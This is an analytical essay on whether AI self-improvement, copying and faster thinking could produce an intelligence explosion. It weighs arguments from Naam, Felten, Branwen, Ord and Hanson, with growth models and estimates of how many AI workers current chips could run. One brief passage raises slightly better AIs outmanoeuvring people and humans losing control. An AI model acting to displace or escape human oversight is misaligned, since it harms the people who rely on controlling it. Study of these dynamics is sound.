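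Chess programs have also gained from better software, however. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in chess performance to computing power, but they cite a study which found that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level. Deep Blue reached that level years later, by examining 200 million positions a second. An AI that found similar improvements in its own software would not have to wait for better hardware.

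Better algorithms may become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish go first and each catch takes longer than the last. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the semiconductor industry kept to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, only by spending enormously more on research, because the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that this "fishing-out" comes from the problems rather than the people working on them, so handing the research to AIs would not remove it. This seems right, but it leaves open whether the AIs' abilities would grow faster than the difficulty, which is the question behind the break-even condition.

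### Whether "linear" depends on the scale

The claim that chess programs improved only linearly depends on the choice of units, as the philosopher Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. When ratings rise linearly, this underlying strength rises exponentially. Ord concludes that "linear" and "exponential" describe progress in chess equally well.

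Felten had addressed this objection years earlier, in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He used the name "ExpElo" for a rating that grows exponentially whenever Elo grows linearly, and agreed that the two give identical predictions. He thought Elo was the more natural measure of skill because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone was arguing about AI, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes that are each 200 Elo points wide. These reasons show that chess players find Elo convenient, but they hardly show that equal steps in Elo are equal steps in intelligence.

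Whether the returns diminish depends on the scale used to measure them. Each tenfold increase in computing adds 242 points on the Elo scale and multiplies a program's strength by about four on the odds scale. A third scale is the share of points that the program would win against a fixed opponent who started as its equal. That share rises from 50% to 80% with the first tenfold increase, then to 94% and 98.5% with the next two, so the gains shrink quickly.

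Even the odds scale shows diminishing returns to computing, since ten times the input brings only four times the output. If machine design followed the same pattern, it would improve with roughly the 0.6th power of the designer's intelligence, and Felten's equation would give growth like T^2.5 instead of T log T. When T increased tenfold, intelligence would then rise about 300-fold, compared with 10- to 20-fold in his version. Neither version gives exponential growth, let alone an explosion.

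According to Forethought, a quantity reaches infinity by some date if and only if its logarithm does. Switching between Elo and odds therefore cannot create or remove a literal singularity. It can, however, change whether growth is "exponential" or "linear", and Thorstad's generalisation relies on those terms.

The protection fails when one of the two measures has a maximum. Ord's example is a system that makes fewer and fewer mistakes. The average time between its failures could rise to infinity by a certain date, while the percentage of answers it gets right would only reach 100%. Chess skill may have a maximum too, because nobody can play better than perfectly. In 2018, when the best programs were rated 3400 to 3500, CITP reported computer scientist Ken Regan's estimate that perfect play would rate about 3600. Felten therefore expected progress to flatten within a few years. But flattening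 near a task's maximum is not evidence that progress in machine design will flatten, unless machine design is also near its maximum.

Thorstad's challenge to produce an exponential measure now has a partial answer. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, and Forethought describes recent growth in this "time horizon" as exponential or perhaps faster. Ord himself warns against drawing strong conclusions from it. He considers it similar to the time between failures, and thinks it could become infinite for METR's tasks while the system still lacked human abilities such as learning efficiently from a few examples.

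These curves are also limited as evidence. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis, that design ability keeps pace with intelligence, by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that the difference in their design ability was fairly small, but Turing's work led to the computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available, and cannot show that high returns will last. He points to world population, whose growth in the 20th century led some researchers in 1960 to fit a curve that became infinite in 2026. Growth has since slowed, and the United Nations expects a peak of around 11 billion.

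Ord's mathematics supports Thorstad here, but it also weakens Felten's argument. Whether a process explodes depends on its returns over its whole course, so measuring only part of it can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Sixty years of chess are better evidence than one remark about Turing, but they cover only one task over a limited range.

### Branwen's reconstruction

Naam and Felten both connect diminishing returns to computational complexity without spelling out every step. *Complexity no Bar to AI* fills in the gaps to give an argument of eight steps, which run roughly as follows:

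1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve belong to hard complexity classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Agents can solve tasks in these classes only when the problems are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than the others.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small consequences in the long run.
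6. An AI that becomes the best agent will therefore have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has only small consequences, so do all AIs together.
8. AIs will therefore have only small consequences in total.

Branwen accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but thinks each of the first five steps is false or questionable. He treats the seventh separately because it concerns the number of AIs rather than their ability.

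The reconstruction is broader than Naam's argument because it covers everything an AI might do in the world, whereas Naam's calculation requires only that designing a better mind be hard. Someone could reject all five steps for delivery routes and stock markets and still believe that AI research gets harder as it progresses. Branwen's replies are therefore more effective against the claim that AIs could never have much effect than against the claim that self-improvement will slow down.

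### Hard problems and good-enough answers

The first two steps depend on the mistaken assumption that people need the hardest version of a problem solved. Branwen notes that logistics companies plan routes all the time even though the travelling salesman problem is NP-hard. If a slightly longer route is acceptable, programs can handle far more points than the 85,900 in the largest problem solved exactly. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible tour, a difference of less than 500 metres on a trip of 1,000 kilometres.

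The same is true of planning. Programs can translate a planning problem into a logical formula and then search for values that make it true, which is another NP-hard task. *Complexity no Bar to AI* describes a planner that found a plan from a formula with 1.46 million variables and more than 141 million conditions. Formulas from real planning problems have a structure that the worst cases lack.

People can also change the problem. A warehouse robot does not need human eyesight if the floor has painted lines or barcodes, and a self-driving car can use laser sensors that would only distract a human driver. Branwen regards changing the problem as more important in practice than any advance in algorithms.

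Naam knew that approximations exist, since his chemistry example relies on them. But an approximate answer may be wrong, which he called an important caveat for an AI trying to redesign itself. A delivery company loses little if its route is slightly too long, but an error in the design of a new mind might ruin that mind. Hertling's rounds of testing are one way to catch such errors, though they take time.

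Readers of Branwen's essay objected that it goes too far in concluding that complexity classes offer "little guidance" about what AIs can do. A problem's complexity class is enough for a fair guess at how hard the problem will be in practice, though there are exceptions in both directions. Sorting a list takes few steps in theory and is easy in practice, while simulating quantum systems exactly on ordinary computers seems to take exponentially many steps and is very hard in practice. The guess improves if one considers typical cases and approximate answers instead of worst cases and exact ones. This correction seems reasonable. It treats complexity as evidence about particular tasks, perhaps including designing minds, but not as a general barrier.

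The third step, that the best agent can be only slightly ahead, leaves out speed and resources. Complexity classes by design ignore "constant factors", the differences between machines or programs that stay the same however large the problem becomes. Branwen points out that specialised chips and careful programming can make a program several orders of magnitude faster, and argues that this is often enough to let it handle problems two or ten times as large.

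Whether he is right depends on the problem. If the work grows with the cube of the problem's size, a computer 1,000 times as fast can handle a problem 10 times as large. The gain is much smaller for exact solutions of the travelling salesman problem. A computer that can just manage 33 cities with Bellman's method would manage 42 if it were 1,000 times as fast, and 51 if it were a million times as fast. Step 3 is therefore nearly true for tasks that require exponential work, but it fails for the many tasks where a good approximation is enough.

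Branwen quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson on why this may not matter. P ≠ NP would limit every digital computer, and plausibly the human brain too, so it does not favour people over machines. Aaronson writes that to defeat humanity, robots would only need to be smarter than people and have "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us, not to solve every NP problem quickly. (A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually works.) A Go program, for example, can beat every human player even though working out the perfect result from any position on a large board is probably beyond any computer anyone will ever build.

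Kaj Sotala reaches a similar conclusion about forecasting in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* Predicting further ahead in an unpredictable world can require exponentially more measurements and computing, so even a superhuman mind might have a limited advantage over people. But the existence of limits on prediction does not imply that humans are near them. Sotala concludes that an AI could probably still improve substantially on human intelligence, and that a fairly rapid rise cannot be ruled out.

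### Large rewards from small advantages

Branwen's counterexamples to step 4, which links success at a task to its reward, mostly come from competition. A horse that wins by a fraction of a second takes the prize. A shipping company with a profit margin of a few per cent gains a great deal from planning that removes the last 1–2% of waste. If a firm had a 3% profit margin and shipping made up 60% of its costs, cutting the shipping bill by 2% would raise its profit by more than a third.

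He makes the same argument from animals. A house mouse has 71 million neurons, 284 times as many as a fly, but it is hard to believe it is 284 times as clever. A cat has about 11 times as many as a mouse, and a human 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron seems to have added less and less to what the animal could do, but these diminishing returns did not prevent humans from remaking the planet.

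The history of the human brain is harder to interpret than this suggests. *New report*, a summary of a 2013 study by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, raises the possibility that natural selection for intelligence grew stronger as human ancestors evolved. If it did, the late growth in their abilities might reflect stronger selection rather than good returns. One question Yudkowsky examined was how the fossil record would differ if returns had diminished.

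Examples from races and markets show how slightly better AIs could displace or outmanoeuvre people, which matters if the worry is that humans will lose control. But in these examples one competitor's gain is largely another's loss, so they do not show that the world as a whole would change much faster.

In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten tried to estimate the value of better performance directly. He considered tasks such as recognising faces, in which each answer is right or wrong and the AI's error rate falls exponentially. Suppose a right answer is worth $1, a wrong one is worth nothing and people are wrong 10% of the time. An AI adds nothing until it overtakes people. With a 5% error rate it adds 5 cents per decision, and with 1% it adds 9 cents. Even a perfect AI adds only 10 cents, so the value rises in roughly a single step and then stays level.

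Felten admitted that this argument was incomplete, since doing one task better may allow people to do others better. That effect could be large. If a project has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, 37% of projects succeed with an error rate of 1% per step, and 90% succeed with a rate of 0.1%. In Felten's model this improvement is worth less than a cent per decision, but here it more than doubles the number of successful projects. Branwen describes careers similarly, as a "leaky pipeline" in which a small gain at every stage produces a large gain at the end.

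The post *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* suggests how this fits with the evidence from chess. It models intelligence as the logarithm of computing power, but holds that the chance of success at a given task follows an S-shaped curve as intelligence increases. An AI far below the level a task requires nearly always fails, and a moderate rise in intelligence can make success nearly certain. Linear gains in intelligence would then produce sudden changes in what AIs can do.

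Step 5 assumes that small advantages stay small, and Branwen answers with a chess example in which an advantage grows over repeated games. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, the highest any human has reached, while the program Komodo was rated about 3358 in 2016. By the Elo formula, Komodo should score about 94% per game. If one treats that figure as its chance of winning each game and ignores draws, Komodo would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time, and Carlsen's chance of winning would fall from about 6% in a single game to about 0.2% in the match.

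Branwen also compares small advantages to compound interest. An investor who earns 8% a year instead of 7% has 59% more money after 50 years, because the extra percentage point is available every year, however rich the investor becomes. Self-improvement would compound in the same way only if each generation of AI gained about the same percentage as the last, whereas Naam calculated that the gains would shrink from 41% to 19% to 9%. Compounding can also favour the sceptics. Thorstad points out that even a slight fall in research productivity would become very large if repeated over many cycles of self-improvement.

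## Copying: whether enough human-level minds would suffice

Step 7 of Branwen's reconstruction is that if each AI has only small consequences, so do all AIs together. This might be true of a handful of AIs, but anyone with a program and a spare computer can make another copy of it, and enough small effects can add up to a large one. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Branwen argues that AIs could transform the world this way even if none could solve a problem that is too hard for people.

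### Emulated people

Branwen compares the emulated people in his example with AlphaZero, a program that plays the board game Go. Producing a human world champion takes a pool of millions of children and at least 15 years of training, whereas anyone who has AlphaZero can copy it to another computer. Emulated people would be just as easy to copy. He expects them to change what death means, speed up neuroscience and transform the economy. If human-level minds could run on smartphones and came to outnumber biological humans, he would be surprised if their numbers alone did not produce a Singularity.

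The argument depends heavily on how much computing one emulation needs, because a single emulated researcher who occupied a whole supercomputer would change very little.

In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom describe scanning a brain in fine detail, building a software model of its parts and connections, and running the model. They argue that engineers could do this without understanding how the brain produces intelligence, as long as they had a complete record of the parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. If so, people could create human-level AI without discovering the algorithms behind thought, and emulation would require even less algorithmic skill than Branwen's argument does.

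The amount of computing depends on how much detail the model must include, which nobody knew.

| What the model includes | Operations per second for one human brain | Earliest year $1 million would buy such a computer, as projected in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 to 2023 |
| Single neurons and their connections | 10¹⁸ | 2019 to 2042 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 to 2068 |
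| The chemistry of metabolism as well | 10²⁵ | 2044 to 2087 |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 to 2201 |

The earlier date in each row applies if all computing improves as fast as supercomputers did, and the later date applies if it improves as slowly as ordinary computers did. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if the electrical level is detailed enough, human emulations should be possible before mid-century. Hardware that could run ten million emulations at the first level could run only one at the third.

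Naam also believes that emulation is possible, but he argues that the simpler models may leave out something important. When he wrote, simulated neurons had no receptors for drugs or for the brain's own chemical signals, and the simulations omitted glial cells, which outnumber neurons and seem to matter for thinking. He expects early emulations to have some deficit or mental illness, which their copies would share.

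The roadmap contains little about how emulations would affect the world. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that the economic impact of copyable brains "could be immense", but their workshop left social and economic questions aside.

### Hanson's em economy

*The Age of Em*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2016), takes up those questions. It assumes that emulations ("ems") are cheap to make and applies standard economics to the result. An employer could train one em for a job and then copy it a million times.

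This would push wages down. Hanson explained in Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans?* that the wage for each kind of work must fall to the sum of the hardware rent, the training cost divided by the number of trained copies, and the cost of getting two productive ems to compete for the job. If a million copies share a $1 million training cost, training adds only a dollar per copy. Hanson expects nearly all wages to end up within about a factor of four of the hardware cost.

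Hanson estimates that the em economy would double every few weeks. At one doubling every four weeks, it would grow about 8,000-fold in a year. His main reason is that factories could make labour as quickly as they make machines. In today's economy, extra machines bring diminishing returns because the number of workers grows slowly. In a textbook model where machines account for a third of production, doubling the machines alone raises output by only 26%. If factories can double the workers too, output doubles, and the larger economy can build twice as many factories.

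Hanson's scenario doesn't require any mind to be more intelligent than a human. He assumes that brains remain too poorly understood for anyone to improve ems much. Innovation also matters less to the em economy than to ours, because so much of its growth comes from adding workers and machines. The average worker would still be far better than today's, since most wages would go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people scanned.

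The estimate of a few weeks is less well supported than the mechanism. Hanson bases it partly on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in goods, and partly on a historical trend in which farming economies grew faster than foraging ones and industrial economies faster still. Three eras are very little evidence for the growth rate of a fourth. Hanson also assumes competitive markets with little regulation, and says that strong worldwide limits on copying could prevent the outcome.

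Hanson expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when the first brain emulations arrived. Language models already do a great deal of skilled work, which makes that order of events look unlikely. But his reasoning about growth applies to any AI that can fully replace a human worker and that factories can supply in quantity.

### A partly verbal dispute

Naam agrees with much of this. He thinks digital minds of human ability would be "a big deal", but would not call their arrival a Singularity, because it would not be a division by zero, a vertical asymptote or an event horizon that nobody can see past.

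The division by zero and the asymptote belong to the strict mathematical sense of "Singularity", and Branwen does not claim that emulations would bring about that kind. The two differ only about vocabulary on this point. The event horizon is closer to the loose sense, and there Hanson's book is an awkward example for both sides. An economy that grew thousands of times larger in a year would overturn every expectation about growth, yet Hanson claims to foresee its wages, cities and politics with ordinary social science.

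Naam and Branwen's more substantial disagreement is over whether anyone will build such minds soon. Naam thought companies had no reason to pay for software that might hold its own opinions or ask for a raise, and that ethical questions would slow the research. These objections apply to sentient AI, but a large workforce of copies may not need to be sentient. Naam expected companies to want AI assistants that could follow complex instructions without being sentient. AI companies now sell agents of roughly this kind, though nobody has settled whether those agents are sentient.

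### Naam's calculation with copies

Naam's series levelled off at 4 because each generation consisted of a single AI. That AI supplied 4 units of effort for each unit of its intelligence, and a new mind took effort equal to the square of its own. If several copies work together, the rule becomes:

next intelligence = 2 × √(number of copies × current intelligence)

Suppose two copies of the AI of intelligence 2 work on its successor. Together they supply 16 units of effort, enough to design a mind of intelligence 4. Four copies of that mind supply 64 units, enough to design a mind of intelligence 8, and eight copies of that one can design a mind of intelligence 16. The series now runs 2, 4, 8, 16 and passes 1,000 in the tenth generation. Even with half as many copies in each generation (one, then two, then four), the series runs 2, 2.83, 4.76, 8.72, and each step soon comes very close to a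 doubling.

Designing minds is exactly as hard here as in Naam's version, so his claim that there is no takeoff unless the difficulty is close to linear holds only if the number of AIs stays the same. If the effort rises with the cube of intelligence and the number of copies still doubles, intelligence grows by 41% per generation, which is slower but still exponential. Copies help much less if difficulty is exponential, a case Naam also considered. If each extra unit of intelligence doubles the effort required, doubling the copies adds only a little over one unit per generation.

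The calculation makes several generous assumptions. The most important is that there is always enough hardware to run more copies. If the number of copies stopped growing at N, intelligence would level off at 4 × N. All the lasting growth therefore comes from adding computers, and intelligence doubles only as often as the number of copies does. The calculation also assumes that a more intelligent mind needs no more computing than its predecessor. If twice the intelligence needed twice the computing, the stock of hardware would have to quadruple each generation.

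The rule also treats two AIs of intelligence 2 as equal to one of intelligence 4, as if copies never repeated each other's work or got in each other's way. The duplication penalty, λ, can account for these losses. It is an exponent of at most 1 on the number of copies. With λ at 0.5, four copies get twice as much done as one. If the number of copies doubles each generation, intelligence then rises by 41% per generation instead of 100%. Duplicated work therefore slows growth but doesn't stop it, as long as the copies keep multiplying.

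Naam's real-world example of Intel seems to count against this. Intel employs tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help design the next ones. This led to Moore's law, with a roughly constant doubling time, and no sudden takeoff. But a better processor does not give Intel twice as many engineers. Intel's case shows that better tools for a fairly stable workforce need not cause an explosion, though a workforce that multiplies whenever its products improve might behave differently.

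### When a growing workforce speeds itself up

AIs could run more copies of themselves on the same hardware if they reduced the computation each copy needs. Toby Ord models this in his paper for Forethought, starting from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe human research.

Let A be the efficiency of the AI software, meaning how much human-level work it does with a given amount of computing. Let C be the amount of computing devoted to research. The total research labour, L, is then:

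L = C × A

Doubling the efficiency has the same effect as doubling the number of copies. In Jones's equation, the rate at which A improves depends on the labour and on how far research has already gone:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here δ is the productivity of a single researcher, λ is the duplication penalty, and β measures the strength of the fishing-out effect that Thorstad describes. With a fixed human workforce and β above zero, efficiency grows more slowly than exponentially. But an AI workforce grows as its software improves. Replacing L with C × A gives:

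rate of improvement = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Growth is exponential if the exponent on A is exactly 1, and faster than exponential if it is greater than 1, which happens when λ is greater than β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the labour and so multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ, but it also makes a further percentage gain harder by a factor of 2^β. The next doubling therefore comes sooner than the last if λ is greater than β, and later if λ is less than β.

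The following cases keep the amount of computing fixed and assume the first doubling takes 12 months. The values of λ and β are illustrations, not estimates.

| | λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 | λ = β | λ = 0.5, β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 10.1 months | 12 months | 14.3 months |
| Third doubling | 8.5 months | 12 months | 17.0 months |
| Tenth doubling | 2.5 months | 12 months | 57 months |
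| Time for ten doublings, about a 1,000-fold gain | 5.2 years | 10 years | 24.6 years |
| Later course | infinite after 6.3 years | exponential | ever slower |

A modest change in two exponents makes the difference between an explosion and a slow decline in the rate of growth. The labour model is also more demanding than Naam's calculation with copies, in which intelligence grew exponentially at any fixed power of difficulty because somebody kept supplying hardware. The workforce in the labour model has to generate its own growth, and it can do so at an increasing rate only if λ exceeds β.

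The meaning of r varies between papers on this subject. Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, while other authors use it for the ratio λ/β. Both equal 1 when λ = β, so either shows which side of the threshold a case falls on, but their values differ elsewhere. In the explosive case in the table, Ord's r is 1.25 and the ratio is 1.5.

Human history offers some support for the idea that more minds alone can speed up progress. Forethought cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years, population grew at a rate roughly proportional to its size. More people produced more ideas, and better technology could feed more people, though the human brain changed little for most of that time. This loop weakened once richer societies began to have fewer children. AI developers could restore it, because they can turn extra income directly into more workers. But we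 can't determine λ and β for AI research from this long record, and Thorstad's example of the 1960 population forecast shows the risk of extrapolating from it.

Ord adds that this is really a model of an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a "labour explosion", rather than an intelligence explosion. The AIs become more numerous while each remains about as good at research as a person. He suggests treating the result as something like a lower bound, since AIs could also try to make themselves more intelligent whenever that was the better use of their time.

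A labour explosion requires the AI workforce as a whole to be superhuman at designing algorithms. It must find more efficient algorithms much faster than human researchers did, or A would not rise so quickly. But no single AI has to surpass the best human researcher at anything, and the explosion does not depend on a fast solution to any NP-hard problem.

More copies may also fail to supply abilities that the original lacks. Much recent progress in AI has come from training on tasks whose answers a program can check, and Ord points out that performance may level off on other tasks. Even unlimited computing power might then leave the AIs worse than people at some kinds of work. This is less of a problem for emulations, which would start with the full range of human abilities. Ord also thinks that limits on how quickly each round of improvement can happen would prevent a literal infinity, even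 with λ above β.

### How many copies could run

Estimates of the possible AI workforce all come from one formula:

number of workers = computing capacity ÷ computing needed by one worker

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published in October 2025, applies it to OpenAI's model GPT-5. The research group measured both quantities in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. It estimated that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, to run its models. Epoch AI combined what these chips could produce with data on ChatGPT use and arrived at about 19 trillion tokens a day.

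The computing that one AI worker needs is harder to estimate, and Epoch AI tried two methods. A person thinks at roughly 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If each GPT-5 token did as much work as a human one, OpenAI could run 80 million workers. On METR's software tasks, however, GPT-5 needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a working day takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could run 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 400,000 and 300 million.

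Earlier forecasts estimated the number of AI workers by dividing computing capacity by the computing power of a human brain. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, OpenAI's chips could run only about 100,000 workers. (Epoch AI calls this about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only 70 times larger.) The same chips could run far fewer emulations. They could run a little over 100 people at Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for single neurons, or one person at about a hundredth of normal speed at the figure for electrical activity. The case for large numbers therefore looks much stronger for trained AI than for the emulations in Branwen's example.

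The estimate of 7 million covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees. The world's workforce is also hundreds of times as large, and Epoch AI says 7 million AIs would not be enough for explosive economic growth even if they could do every job. AI research is a much smaller field. Epoch AI puts the staff of all the leading AI companies at about 10,000, so 7 million AIs that could do their work would multiply the research workforce by 700. With λ at 0.5, research would then go about 26 times as fast, unless something else held it back, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments.

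*Counting AGIs*, a forum post from 2024, makes a similar comparison. It notes that thousands or tens of thousands of human researchers have driven progress in AI, so a similar or larger number of human-level AI workers should speed it up substantially. It also lists reasons why this might not lead to superintelligence, including that AI might reach an unexpected plateau at around the human level.

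By May 2026, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s for all purposes, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, up from an estimated 1.1 million the previous autumn. If nothing else had changed, the 2025 method would now give about 11 million workers.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could produce if they all ran one large open model. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They could generate 20 billion tokens a second in response to short requests, but only 500 million, one-fortieth as many, when each request came with 128,000 tokens of material to read, as it often does when an AI agent works on a large program. If each AI worker used 0.8 to 8 million tokens per working day, the chips could support about 200 million to 2 billion workers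 on the short requests and 5 to 54 million on the long ones.

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports a newer estimate of how many AI agents could soon exist, with an upper bound of nearly 2 billion, assuming they run on cheap models. An agent is not necessarily equal to a human worker, and cheap models are less capable than the best ones. Even so, by this estimate, the billions of AIs Branwen describes are at the limit of what present hardware can run, though they would not yet have human ability at every task.

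Forecasts for a single company go higher than the estimate of 7 million. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) expects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million AIs at 50 times human thinking speed, which is as much total thinking as 50 million AIs at human speed. The forecast is about superintelligent AIs and assumes large gains in algorithmic efficiency, so it goes well beyond copying human-level minds.

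### Falling prices and scarce chips

The cost of running an AI of a given ability has fallen quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest price of reaching particular scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop.

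If this held for research, the money that paid for one AI researcher would pay for 13 of the same ability a year later. The price falls fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to about 4.7-fold after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium at first, which competition soon removes. In that case, part of the early fall comes from smaller profit margins and would not free any chips to run more copies.

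Readers of their article raised two more objections. One was that investors have allowed AI companies to sell at a loss, so prices may understate costs. The other was that a benchmark question leaves out much of what real work requires, such as repeated attempts, checking, and a person to approve the result. Both seem fair, and the second means the cost of a finished piece of research has probably fallen less than 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye themselves call benchmarks an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market.

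The supply of computing is growing more slowly than prices are falling. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The capacity to run agents has grown faster, because it depends on memory as well as raw calculation, and newer chips have improved in both. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth with a 2.6-fold rise in raw computing capacity.

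That pace is unlikely to last. A Russian news report on the same data, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), attributes much of the rise to one unusually large step between chip generations. On Epoch AI's index, Nvidia's GB300 can do eight times as much agent work as the older H200, but the next generation should improve on the GB300 only about 2.2-fold. The index also measures potential performance, and in a test with one large model, the GB300 reached about half the predicted speed.

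Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to run a fixed model to grow about 3.4-fold a year, doubling every seven months. In the calculation with copies, each generation of AI could therefore take seven months and still have twice as much hardware as the one before. But demand for tokens seems to be growing about tenfold a year, so AI researchers would have to compete with paying customers for chips. A company could shift chips from customers to research, but it would lose revenue.

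Building chips faster than this would be difficult. Epoch AI notes that companies already spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI equipment and buildings, and that a further acceleration would require dramatic changes in the economy. Hanson's em economy would be such a change, with AI workers building the factories that make more AI workers. Until AIs can do that work, the number of copies depends on human industry and the efficiency of the software.

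Electricity may also limit the number of copies. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the limit depends on how many tokens a unit of useful work takes, which researchers have measured poorly. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI show how much this matters. Suppose each H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. If 480,000 of them do the work of 7 million people, each AI worker uses about 100 watts, and a billion would need about 3% of the electricity the world now generates. At the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the same chips do the work of only 400,000 people, and a billion AI workers would need about half of the world's electricity. More efficient chips would lower both figures.

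## Speed: whether faster thinking would suffice

A company with spare computing power can run more copies of an AI or run the same copies faster. Even if the amount of thinking is equal, the results differ. Ten copies can share a project only if its parts can be done at the same time, and they lose some effort to duplication. With λ at 0.5, ten copies do about 3.2 times as much research as one. A single mind running ten times as fast does ten times as much, because it never repeats a colleague's work, and it can work through a long proof in which each step depends on the one before. Developers could also run an AI more slowly on weaker hardware. Vinge mentioned the far-fetched possibility of a human-equivalent mind that would be "literally slow" for this reason.

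### The Manhattan Project in one second

Chalmers made the case for speed when he answered McDermott's doubts about AI++, meaning AI as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. He argued that even if evolution has already brought human minds close to the best algorithms for thinking, explosions of speed and population might produce something very close to AI++. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. Such a being might fall short of AI++, but he thought it would be at least as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. McDermott had allowed for hundreds of AI+ systems, and a being that did the work of hundreds of those would be further ahead still.

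To do the Manhattan Project's five years of thinking in one second, a team of the same size would have to think about 158 million times as fast as people do. AI 2027's forecast for a leading company assumed a factor of 50. Chalmers's argument needs only that such a speedup be possible, because he was answering the suggestion that AI++ might be unattainable. But much of the Manhattan Project was physical work, such as building huge plants to separate uranium and make plutonium, which faster thinking alone could not have done.

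Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live through a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. Presumably it would not, but the comparison is also doubtful, since dogs differ from humans in more than speed. Human minds would gain more from speed because people can build on what earlier people wrote down. The people who developed quantum mechanics had much the same brains as the first farmers, and a few centuries of accumulated work made an enormous difference. If fast minds of human ability could do those centuries of work in a year, the result would be a Singularity in the loose sense, whether or not anyone called the minds more intelligent.

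Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher who expects a singularity, asked whether anyone could observe a speed explosion. If a simulated world and all the minds in it sped up by the same factor, their clocks would speed up too, and nobody inside would notice. People outside, still thinking at the old pace, could hardly follow events. Chalmers agreed that outsiders would probably not observe the whole process, but he was more inclined than Hutter to think they would see something. He thought an inward explosion, in which machines get more and more computing from the same matter, would probably still affect its surroundings. An outward explosion, which spreads and takes in more matter, might at least involve a brief period of contact with outsiders or their sudden death. Insiders would probably notice as well, because they could compare themselves with processes that had not sped up. Changes in the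 algorithms would also make a difference that a faster clock does not.

Hutter also found it hard to distinguish gains in speed from gains in intelligence. Chalmers agreed, and thought his one-second Manhattan Project example showed the difficulty. He proposed separating improvements in speed from improvements in algorithms, a distinction he thought people could draw reasonably well, and then stipulating which of them count as "intelligence".

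A faster mind can solve somewhat larger problems in a given time, as a faster computer can. In that sense it surpasses humans on algorithmic tasks, but the speed does not give it new methods or make a new class of problems solvable.

### Machines that speed up their successors

A one-off gain in speed is different from a speed explosion, in which fast machines design faster ones. Toby Ord's paper for Forethought gives a simple version, which he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and that AIs running on those computers then take over the research. Their doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. This is the same series as in Chalmers's example of a literal singularity, except that these machines never become more intelligent. Each doubling requires designing,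 manufacturing and installing a new generation of chips, but the tenth would have to take about 34 hours and the twentieth two minutes.

The model that Solomonoff (1985) published in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* is less tidy. It describes a community of computer scientists, some human and some artificial, whose size is c. The human community alone counts as 1. The amount of computing that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1, and R is the yearly spending on artificial scientists:

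yearly growth of c = R × x

percentage growth rate of x = k × c

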